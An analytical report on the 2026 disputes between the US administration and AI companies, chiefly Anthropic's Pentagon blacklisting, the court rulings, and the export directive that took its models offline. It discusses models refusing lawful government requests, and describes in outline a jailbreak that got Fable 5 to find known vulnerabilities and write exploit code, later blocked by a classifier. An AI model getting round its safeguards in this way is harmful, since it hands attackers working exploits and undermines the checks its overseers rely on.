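| Microsoft | Support for the moratorium; ballroom money; military supply | Licence to ship chips to the Emirates | Free Copilot deal; place on the planned champions list | End of the chip diffusion rule; faster permits | Possible questions about the ballroom |
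| Meta | Inauguration money; $25 million settlement; a Trump-friendly hire | Officials agreed to explore the water permit it requested | Federal agreement on Llama | Faster permits | FTC appeal; planned inquiry into data-centre secrecy |
| xAI | Musk's campaign money and government service; military work on the Pentagon's terms | Kept its federal work after Musk's quarrel with Trump | 42-cent federal sales deal; Pentagon contracts | Justice Department lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act | Planned inquiries into Grok and Musk's contracts |
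| Anthropic | Early classified work; praise for the Action Plan; $1 Claude | None that lasted | $1 federal sales deal, later cancelled; place on the planned champions list | Faster permits | Pentagon blacklisting; export controls in June 2026; FTC subpoena; possible government stake |

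## What refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic and what it gained

Anthropic is the only one of the six companies that the Pentagon has blacklisted, so its case is the best evidence of how open opposition harms a company. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August, relying largely on undisputed facts.

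### From trusted supplier to ultimatum

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude through Palantir since November 2024, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, an earlier decision by Lin. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. In July 2025 it became one of the four companies with defence agreements worth up to $200 million each.

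Claude Gov had looser rules than the commercial product, allowing military customers to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, also lists weapons development as a permitted use. But the rules had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these bans, which existed only in the contract.

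In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its concessions did not lead the Pentagon to ask for less. They also did not lead to larger demands, as critics of accommodation warn concessions do, because the Pentagon had asked for everything at the start. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put the "all lawful uses" clause in every AI contract, which left the department's negotiators little room to make an exception.

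Amodei defended the two bans on different grounds. He thought Claude could not yet operate lethal weapons reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI enabled practices that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove his objection to autonomous weapons, but his objection to surveillance would last at least until Congress changed the law.

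NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the two sides were mainly arguing about who should decide. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. A commander could reasonably object to calling a supplier during an operation, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in military decisions.

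The mistrust grew when an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, questioned the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

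Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too risky to use and the second that the Pentagon could not do without it.

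Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with the company.

Hegseth signed the formal designation papers on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, in the memo justifying the designation, he had described Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security.

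### What OpenAI signed instead

OpenAI accepted the lawful-use standard but says its contract still protects the limits Anthropic wanted. The contract, as amended a few days later, forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans.

The word "deliberate" in OpenAI's wording leaves out part of what worried Amodei. If an analyst asks a model to investigate a foreign suspect, and the model also compiles detailed profiles of the suspect's American relatives, the analyst may not have deliberately spied on the relatives. But OpenAI's wording may be stronger in another respect, because it could also protect a single person, while Anthropic's ban covered only mass surveillance.

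A limit in a contract is useful only if the supplier can detect a violation and act on it. OpenAI's cloud filters and security-cleared staff give it an advantage over Anthropic here, if it has described them accurately. But outsiders have seen only part of the contract, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI may switch off a model after a violation or whether the Pentagon could make it remove a filter.

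The Pentagon's flexibility with OpenAI suggests that wording was not the only obstacle to a deal with Anthropic. While they were blacklisting Anthropic, officials gave OpenAI a promise about commercially bought data, an issue that was reportedly a major sticking point with Anthropic. But Michael was also offering Anthropic new wording that week, so the Pentagon may have been ready to compromise with both companies.

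### Amodei's leaked memo

The Information, a technology news site, published Amodei's "safety theater" memo to his staff on 4 March. In the passages Lin quotes, Amodei also called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "just straight up lies". He concluded that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation, and had held "our red lines with integrity".

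In his later apology, Amodei disowned the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views, but he did not say he was wrong about the administration's motives.

There is good evidence that politics played some part. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in the post that cut it off. Hegseth accused it of hiding behind "effective altruism", a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety. But the Pentagon had paid for and praised Claude while Anthropic was campaigning for regulation. The Pentagon also kept buying from xAI after Musk's public quarrel with Trump. Politics may therefore explain the severity of the punishment better than it explains the dispute itself.

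Hegseth signed the designation the day before The Information published the memo, so the memo cannot have caused it. The government still cited the memo in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and on 9 March the company challenged the designations in two courts. Lin heard the California case, and three judges of the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) heard the other in Washington.

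| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
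| The Pentagon's procedural failures | Serious | Harmless |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation on 27 August | The judges upheld it, 2 to 1, on 25 September |

Lin read the California law as covering hidden attacks by hostile parties. Anthropic had openly told the Pentagon what it would not allow and offered to help it switch suppliers. Lin wrote that a technology supplier does not become an adversary by asking "probing questions" or insisting on particular terms.

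Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in Washington, based his conclusion on the word "manipulate". He reasoned that a person can manipulate something by arranging or controlling it, without meaning harm. In his view, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* quotes his conclusion that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He and Judge Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because her case involved a narrower law.

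On this reading of the law, a company can be a supply-chain risk even if it openly trains its model to refuse a dangerous request. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could probably apply the law to any of them. OpenAI's filters make its limits easier to enforce, but they might count as manipulation too if they blocked something the Pentagon considered lawful, which could expose OpenAI to the same designation.

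The government had a reasonable worry that Claude might refuse a request during a military operation, which could be dangerous. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, made a broader version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He wrote that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

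But the CDC had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before the department uses it, and Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model it has delivered. Tests can still miss things. At a hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so unpredictability alone does not explain why the government singled out Anthropic.

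The difference between the laws also does not explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation. The First Amendment protects free speech under both laws, and the cases involved the same facts and record, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. In April the three Washington judges wrote that Anthropic's refusal was "the impetus" for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The majority kept that view in September.

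The government's best argument was that the Pentagon punished Anthropic only after it refused the clause, even though the company had spoken out about AI safety for years. Lin replied that Anthropic's two bans had also existed for years, and that nobody in the government had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. The refusal and the publicity came so close together that their timing doesn't show which mattered more.

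Michael's memo is better evidence because he wrote down his reasons. He cited Anthropic's contract terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin thought the contract dispute alone would not have led to the punishment, since the private negotiations had been respectful throughout. The memo partly supports her, because it shows that Anthropic's public criticism was one of the Pentagon's reasons. But it also shows that the refusal mattered. A company's independence includes the freedom to refuse and to criticise, so the Pentagon penalised Anthropic's independence whichever court was right.

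The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's shortcuts. The Pentagon's own rules for the California designation required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Instead, Michael wrote a four-page assessment himself while he was negotiating with Anthropic. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later he dropped that claim and cited only the risk that a future update might contain something harmful. Lin saw these changes as signs that officials had looked for a justification after making the decision.

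In the Washington case, the Pentagon did not give Anthropic the notice and chance to respond that the law normally requires. The majority called this harmless because hearing from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's mind, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under that reasoning, a company has less protection the more determined an official is to punish it.

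Anthropic did not win everything in California either. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from someone else.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by President George H. W. Bush, dissented. In her reading, officials cannot use the law to blacklist a contractor for "honest and upfront enforcement" of its limits, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. She was interpreting the same law as Katsas and Rao, so the result was not certain even under the broader statute.

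On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor. The company also warned that American firms could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 18 November the administration asked the full court to deny the request, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

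Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but they are weaker evidence of how likely it is to do so, because they leave out cases that the court declined to rehear. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote.

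The Pentagon has shown little sign of softening. Hegseth responded to the September ruling with "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk". His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the ruling "completely validates the Department's position". In October a spokesperson declined to discuss the rehearing request because the case was still in court.

### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic's federal customers left quickly. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration withdrew Claude from its AI service for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked it. The State Department, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security followed within days. The agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

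It is less clear whether the Pentagon cancelled the defence agreement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. But the government told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated, which Lin attributed to her preliminary injunction of 26 March temporarily blocking the government's actions. Anthropic could have lost at most $200 million on the July 2025 agreement, minus whatever the Pentagon had already paid.

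Private customers were potentially much more important. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Defence contractors began reviewing whether they could keep using Claude.

Anthropic estimated that it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue, if all the government's restrictions took effect and it could no longer do business with federal agencies or defence contractors. According to Lin, the government did not rebut these figures. Lin's injunction blocked much of what the estimate assumed within a month, so the estimate does not measure what Anthropic actually lost.

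The lawsuit also removed the order that threatened Anthropic most. Hegseth had told military contractors to stop all business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Google supplies the Pentagon and owns a large stake in Anthropic, so the order, taken literally, could have cut Anthropic off from one of its main investors.

In court the government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for that part of the order. The Justice Department said contractors could use Claude outside Pentagon work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The department also said the California designation did not stop contractors from using a generally licensed version of Claude to write software for a Pentagon system, though the Pentagon could forbid that separately. Anthropic would have found these concessions much harder to get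 through quiet negotiation, since government lawyers made them while defending the order before a judge.

The Washington designation stayed in force throughout. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case continued. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during a war, MeriTalk reported. The designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not ban it from the rest of the government. So Anthropic may still lose most of its defence revenue without losing all the billions in its forecast.

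The Pentagon did not stop using Claude immediately. Hegseth's February order required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and in early March the department's chief information officer gave officials 180 days to remove it. In April, National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* reported that the administration was complying with Lin's injunction, which let government employees and contractors keep using Claude. By then, parts of the government, including the National Security Agency, were also starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

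The department was still removing Claude when the D.C. Circuit ruled in September, five days before what Mondaq describes as the department's deadline for ending all Anthropic-related work. By then it had kept a supposed saboteur's product in at least some of its systems for more than six months. Replacing software that people depend on takes time, which may explain much of the delay, but the delay is hard to reconcile with a fear of imminent sabotage.

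The net cost of refusing also depends on what would have happened if Anthropic had agreed. Lin noted that government lawyers claimed to fear hidden changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed, and concluded that accepting the clause on 27 February would not have protected the company. Her reasoning exposes a weakness in the government's legal case, but Anthropic could probably have avoided the blacklisting by giving up its two bans. Hegseth had threatened the designation specifically if Anthropic refused, and he did not designate OpenAI, Google or xAI after they accepted the Pentagon's terms.

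### What Anthropic gained

Anthropic kept both bans in its own terms, which is its most direct gain in independence. Hegseth's rule on lawful use stayed in place and other companies accepted it, so the refusal did not change the Pentagon's general policy. OpenAI's new surveillance wording is the closest thing to a policy gain. The Pentagon might not have agreed to it so quickly if Anthropic's refusal had not drawn public attention to surveillance.

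The refusal also brought Anthropic unusually broad support. The opening pages of the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) list 15 briefs from outsiders supporting the company and one supporting the Pentagon, from Thayer. Anthropic's supporters included:

- employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities
- former service secretaries and retired senior military officers
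- 149 former judges, together with the Democracy Defenders Fund
- Catholic moral theologians
- civil-liberties groups and free-market organisations.

The long list of supporters did not persuade the majority, but it makes the dispute harder to present as a quarrel between Trump and the left.

Four technology trade groups, including CCIA and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), also supported Anthropic in TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026). CCIA and ITI had sided with the industry against state AI laws that Anthropic wanted to protect, so they were not simply supporting an ally.

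In a brief in the California case, trade groups told Lin that the government's actions had led to "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen", and that their members feared similar treatment. CCIA voiced concern again after the September ruling (Jones, 2026, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*). Microsoft, a direct competitor of Anthropic in some markets, had already backed the company in court.

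These companies and groups defended Anthropic's right to refuse, but they might not refuse anything themselves. Lyskawa (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* that the D.C. Circuit's ruling might make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. If she is right, Anthropic's example may discourage other companies from doing the same, even though the judges said Anthropic was not punished for its speech. Lin's ruling works against this effect by showing contractors that they can challenge retaliation and win.

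### Growth that would have come anyway

The refusal very likely caused much of Claude's rise to the top of the iPhone app chart the day after Trump's order, since the dispute had suddenly put Anthropic in the national news. But free downloads bring in no money by themselves, and some of the new users may soon have left.

Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by about $33 billion between February and May, but this growth is harder to credit to the refusal. At an assumed $20 a month, the company would have needed about 138 million new subscribers to produce that increase from consumers alone, which is implausible in three months. Most of the growth probably came from businesses that wanted Anthropic's models for their work and would have bought them without the dispute.

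Some businesses may have chosen Claude because they admired the refusal or trusted the company more after it. Others stayed away because of the designation. The revenue figures don't distinguish these groups, and they could also hide a large loss. If the blacklisting cost Anthropic $2 billion in annual revenue, the total in May would have been $49 billion without it instead of $47 billion, and an outsider would not have noticed the difference in a company whose revenue had more than tripled.

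In court, the government cited Anthropic's higher valuation and the fact that it was still speaking freely as evidence against it. Lin answered that this was because her injunction had protected the company by restoring its position from before the blacklisting. She was right that growth under an injunction does not show that the restrictions were harmless. For the same reason, Anthropic's revenue in May is weak evidence of how well it would have survived the full punishment.

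Anthropic sold shares to the public in November with the Washington designation still in force. The sale shows that investors accepted the risk, perhaps because the remaining restrictions affected only a small part of the business. It is weaker evidence that the refusal made Anthropic more valuable, because a company growing this fast would probably have attracted investors anyway. A smaller company that depended on the Pentagon for half its revenue might not have survived the 27 days between Trump's order and Lin's injunction.

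## Why the administration restricted Anthropic's models and then made peace

Between February and September 2026 the administration blacklisted Anthropic, reopened talks with it, forced its best models offline and then said it trusted the company. Officials may have softened because Anthropic did what they asked, because of what its models could do, or because the administration was losing in court. Each explanation implies a different order of events, so the dates from April to November help to distinguish them.

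### The talks over Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April and at first gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, selected companies and agencies that used it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Although the company was suing the administration at the time, Jack Clark told a Washington conference that it was sharing details of Mythos with officials and planned further talks, according to The Daily Beast. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned about the model early. He worked with Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, to restore contact between the company and the White House, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

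Anthropic also had a well-connected consultant, Harrison Fields, who had been Trump's deputy press secretary until August 2025. He was the closest Anthropic came to the Trump-friendly hires its competitors made, though he told reporters that he was not on its staff and did not lobby for it. The newsletter PunchUp, which broke the story, dated the arrangement to 2025, while Anthropic dated it to 2024. On either date, it began before the Pentagon blacklisted the company and did not prevent the blacklisting, so it is a weak explanation for the thaw. Anthropic's lobbying spending is a weak explanation for the same reason, since it had already risen from $180,000 a quarter in early 2024 to $1.1 million by the end of 2025.

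Anthropic says it then worked with officials for weeks on the approach behind Trump's testing order of 2 June. If so, the company helped shape a weaker policy than it wanted, because the order made testing voluntary.

Relations were already worsening by the time Trump signed the order. Around the start of June the White House threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the customer was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had cut it off without needing a threat.

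### The 12 June directive

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it. Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, warned Bessent that someone could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get round their safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells its models, so it stood to lose from raising the alarm.

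On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Amodei, at Trump's direction, to say that a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Customers lost Fable by about 10 p.m., Axios reported. When Amodei realised that the letter would take the models offline, he called Lutnick back. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official.

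According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), the letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The letter also cited a regulation that lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence for an item that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China or Russia.

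Mayer Brown considered both uses unprecedented. An earlier rule had covered a model's weights, the numbers a developer produces by training it, but no rule had covered access to a finished model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, while the letter applied to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but Anthropic chose to negotiate.

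### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger from the start. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow weakness, no company could release anything new.

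Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. The company's first statement had not mentioned this code. But every other model Anthropic tried could write the same code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Those were Anthropic's own tests, though cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration. If they were right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing that other models did not already offer. Officials could still reasonably worry that someone who had found a small gap in the safeguards of a model unusually good at hacking would go on to find a bigger one.

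Officials were also angry about Anthropic's attitude. "They screwed us," one told Axios, complaining that the company had known a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway. Others said it had failed to "honor" the testing order. That complaint is weak, because the order was voluntary and only seven days old when Fable came out, so Anthropic could not have given the 30 days the order asks for. Anthropic says that government testers had examined Fable for weeks and that it had explicit approval to release it.

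The charge that Anthropic dismissed Amazon's warning is disputed. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. Both accounts could be true, since a company can offer to fix a product while refusing to withdraw it. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that nearly everything known about the decision is second-hand, and that much of it comes from people with a stake in the story.

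### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already dealt with the problem. The US official said CAISI and the National Security Agency decided that its changes were not good enough. Anthropic then made more changes. The main one was a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests to the model and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

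Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the official's account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right without published findings from CAISI.

Trump softened his stance on Anthropic before the engineers had finished. He met Amodei at the G7 summit in mid-June and then said in an interview that he no longer saw the company as a national security threat, as Constantin reported on 19 June. He also said then that it had "behaved very responsibly", although both models were still offline. A week later Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models.

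The ban had hurt the administration too. Kerry argued that the administration had "set fire to its own strategy" of selling American AI abroad, and quoted a senior European Union official who called the cutoff "another wake-up call". Some American developers replaced Fable with cheaper Chinese models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials therefore had reasons to end the ban quickly whatever Anthropic did.

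Lutnick attached conditions. He wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Reuters saw the letter, and LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026) relayed the Reuters report.

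### Legal compliance or a loss of independence?

Obeying the directive was ordinary legal compliance. Breaking export rules can be a crime, and defying the order would have put Anthropic's employees at risk as well as the company. If the Politico report is right, Amodei refused to withdraw Fable while the request was voluntary and complied only once it became binding. Anthropic criticised the order on the day it arrived. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that standard.

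It is harder to say the same of what Anthropic agreed to afterwards. It promised designated government partners earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and said that its staff would work alongside the government's evaluators. It also promised to provide computing power for government tests and research, and to share its reports on misuse early. The law required none of this, but Lutnick's letter meant that the company could lose its best product again if he decided that it had broken these promises.

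The classifier raises a similar problem, because Anthropic added it to block behaviour that the company considered routine defensive work, and it made the product less useful to customers. Trump's order had set up voluntary testing. Within a month, however, his commerce secretary, Lutnick, wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

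In Anthropic's defence, it had been submitting models for government testing for nearly two years and had long wanted officials to have more power over releases. Giving way to the Commerce Department, which wanted it to add safeguards, also did much less damage to its stated principles than giving way to the Pentagon's demand to remove them would have. But Anthropic lost some freedom to set its own safety rules, because officials could now demand changes without publishing a standard or applying it to anyone else. If a later official used the same threat to make Anthropic weaken a safeguard, the June commitments would look much worse.

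OpenAI also disliked the process, writing that the kind of arrangement that limited GPT-5.6 should not "become the long-term default". Both companies asked the administration for a regular procedure for reviewing new models. Anthropic wanted Congress to write that procedure into law, but Congress had not done so by early December.

### Trust and suspicion in September

On 1 September Mike Allen of Axios asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," Lutnick answered. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." His answer is the most direct evidence for the compliance explanation, because he imposed the controls and later lifted them. But he didn't say whether he trusted Amodei himself, and any official would like people to believe that a company gave in to him.

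The next day Lutnick introduced Tom Brown to a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina. Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, had gone through the technical details with officials in June. Curi reported that Brown told the ministers, "I really love Trump's post", referring to one about the benefits of data centres. Anthropic had by now changed both its messenger and its safeguards, so it is hard to know which change Lutnick was responding to.

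Three weeks later Trump's allies turned on Amodei. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that they had obtained a memo circulating in the White House, written by an outside political adviser to Trump. The memo attacked effective altruism for having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. It also accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for animals. Both Amodeis have said they do not belong to the movement.

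Anthropic had not broken any known promise to the government in those three weeks, but Amodei had publicly called for slower AI development, and the midterm elections were six weeks away. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. The Commerce Department's conditions did not require him to stop talking about danger, but the president's political allies evidently wanted him to.

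The memo was written for Trump but does not seem to have persuaded him. Within days, Trump had a private dinner with Amodei, CBS News reported. Months earlier, White House officials had discouraged a meeting between the two because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president, one official told Curi and Caputo.

### What the White House accord requires

The voluntary accord that Trump and six executives signed on 29 September is one page long. Besides Amodei, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft was not among them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, in which each company promises to:

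1. monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and make sure they do not hack into other systems
2. give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too
4. put an independent committee of its board in charge of reading the results and getting problems fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet to set shared standards.

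No one can enforce these promises directly. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them as voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single way of testing. A company can apparently choose its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. The accord gives no outsider the power to stop the release of a model that the auditor finds dangerous. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims, might be able to act against a company that publicly promised audits and then skipped them, but that would not make the model any safer.

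Amodei came closest to getting a safety measure he had sought. He had wanted outside evaluators, and five other companies promised to use them. In June Anthropic had also proposed a shared voluntary standard for frontier developers, and the signatories' meetings might produce one. If the five companies keep their word, their models will get more outside scrutiny, which would be a gain for safety. It would not be influence over government policy, though, because the government neither accepted nor imposed any duties. The four promises also don't cover how officials review new models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both complained about in June.

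Trump presented the accord as evidence that new rules were unnecessary. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. The accord leaves room for later laws, but two months afterwards Congress had not written its steps into law. Signing it also did not end the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The explanations against the order of events

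| Step | Compliance | Capability | Legal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: talks over Mythos | Fails: Anthropic was suing and had kept its limits on military use | Fits: Mythos had just alarmed officials | Unclear: one court had helped Anthropic and another had refused to |
| 12 June: directive | Fits if Anthropic dismissed Amazon's warning | Partly fits: the model was powerful, but weaker ones could do what Amazon had found | Fails: no ruling prompted it |
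| 19 June: Trump's praise | Fits: Anthropic had obeyed | Fails: the model had not changed | Fails: no court had ruled against the directive |
| 30 June: controls lifted | Fits: Anthropic had made changes and promises | Partly fits: same model, stronger safeguards | Possible: the legal basis was doubtful and a customer had sued |
| 1 September: "We trust Anthropic" | Fits | Fails: no new ability prompted it | Fits: a judge had ruled for Anthropic five days earlier |
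| Late September: memo against Amodei | Fails, unless compliance includes silence about danger | Fails | Fails: it followed a victory for Anthropic |
| Late September: dinner and accord | Partly fits: Amodei signed, but had not withdrawn his warnings | Partly fits: hacking by AI agents had made safety urgent | Fails: an appeals court had just ruled against Anthropic |

Legal pressure is the weakest explanation for the reconciliation. If officials had been backing down because of the courts, they would probably have become tougher after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation on 25 September. Instead, Trump welcomed Amodei to the White House a few days later. Court rulings limited what agencies could do to Anthropic, but there is little sign that they made anyone in the administration friendlier.

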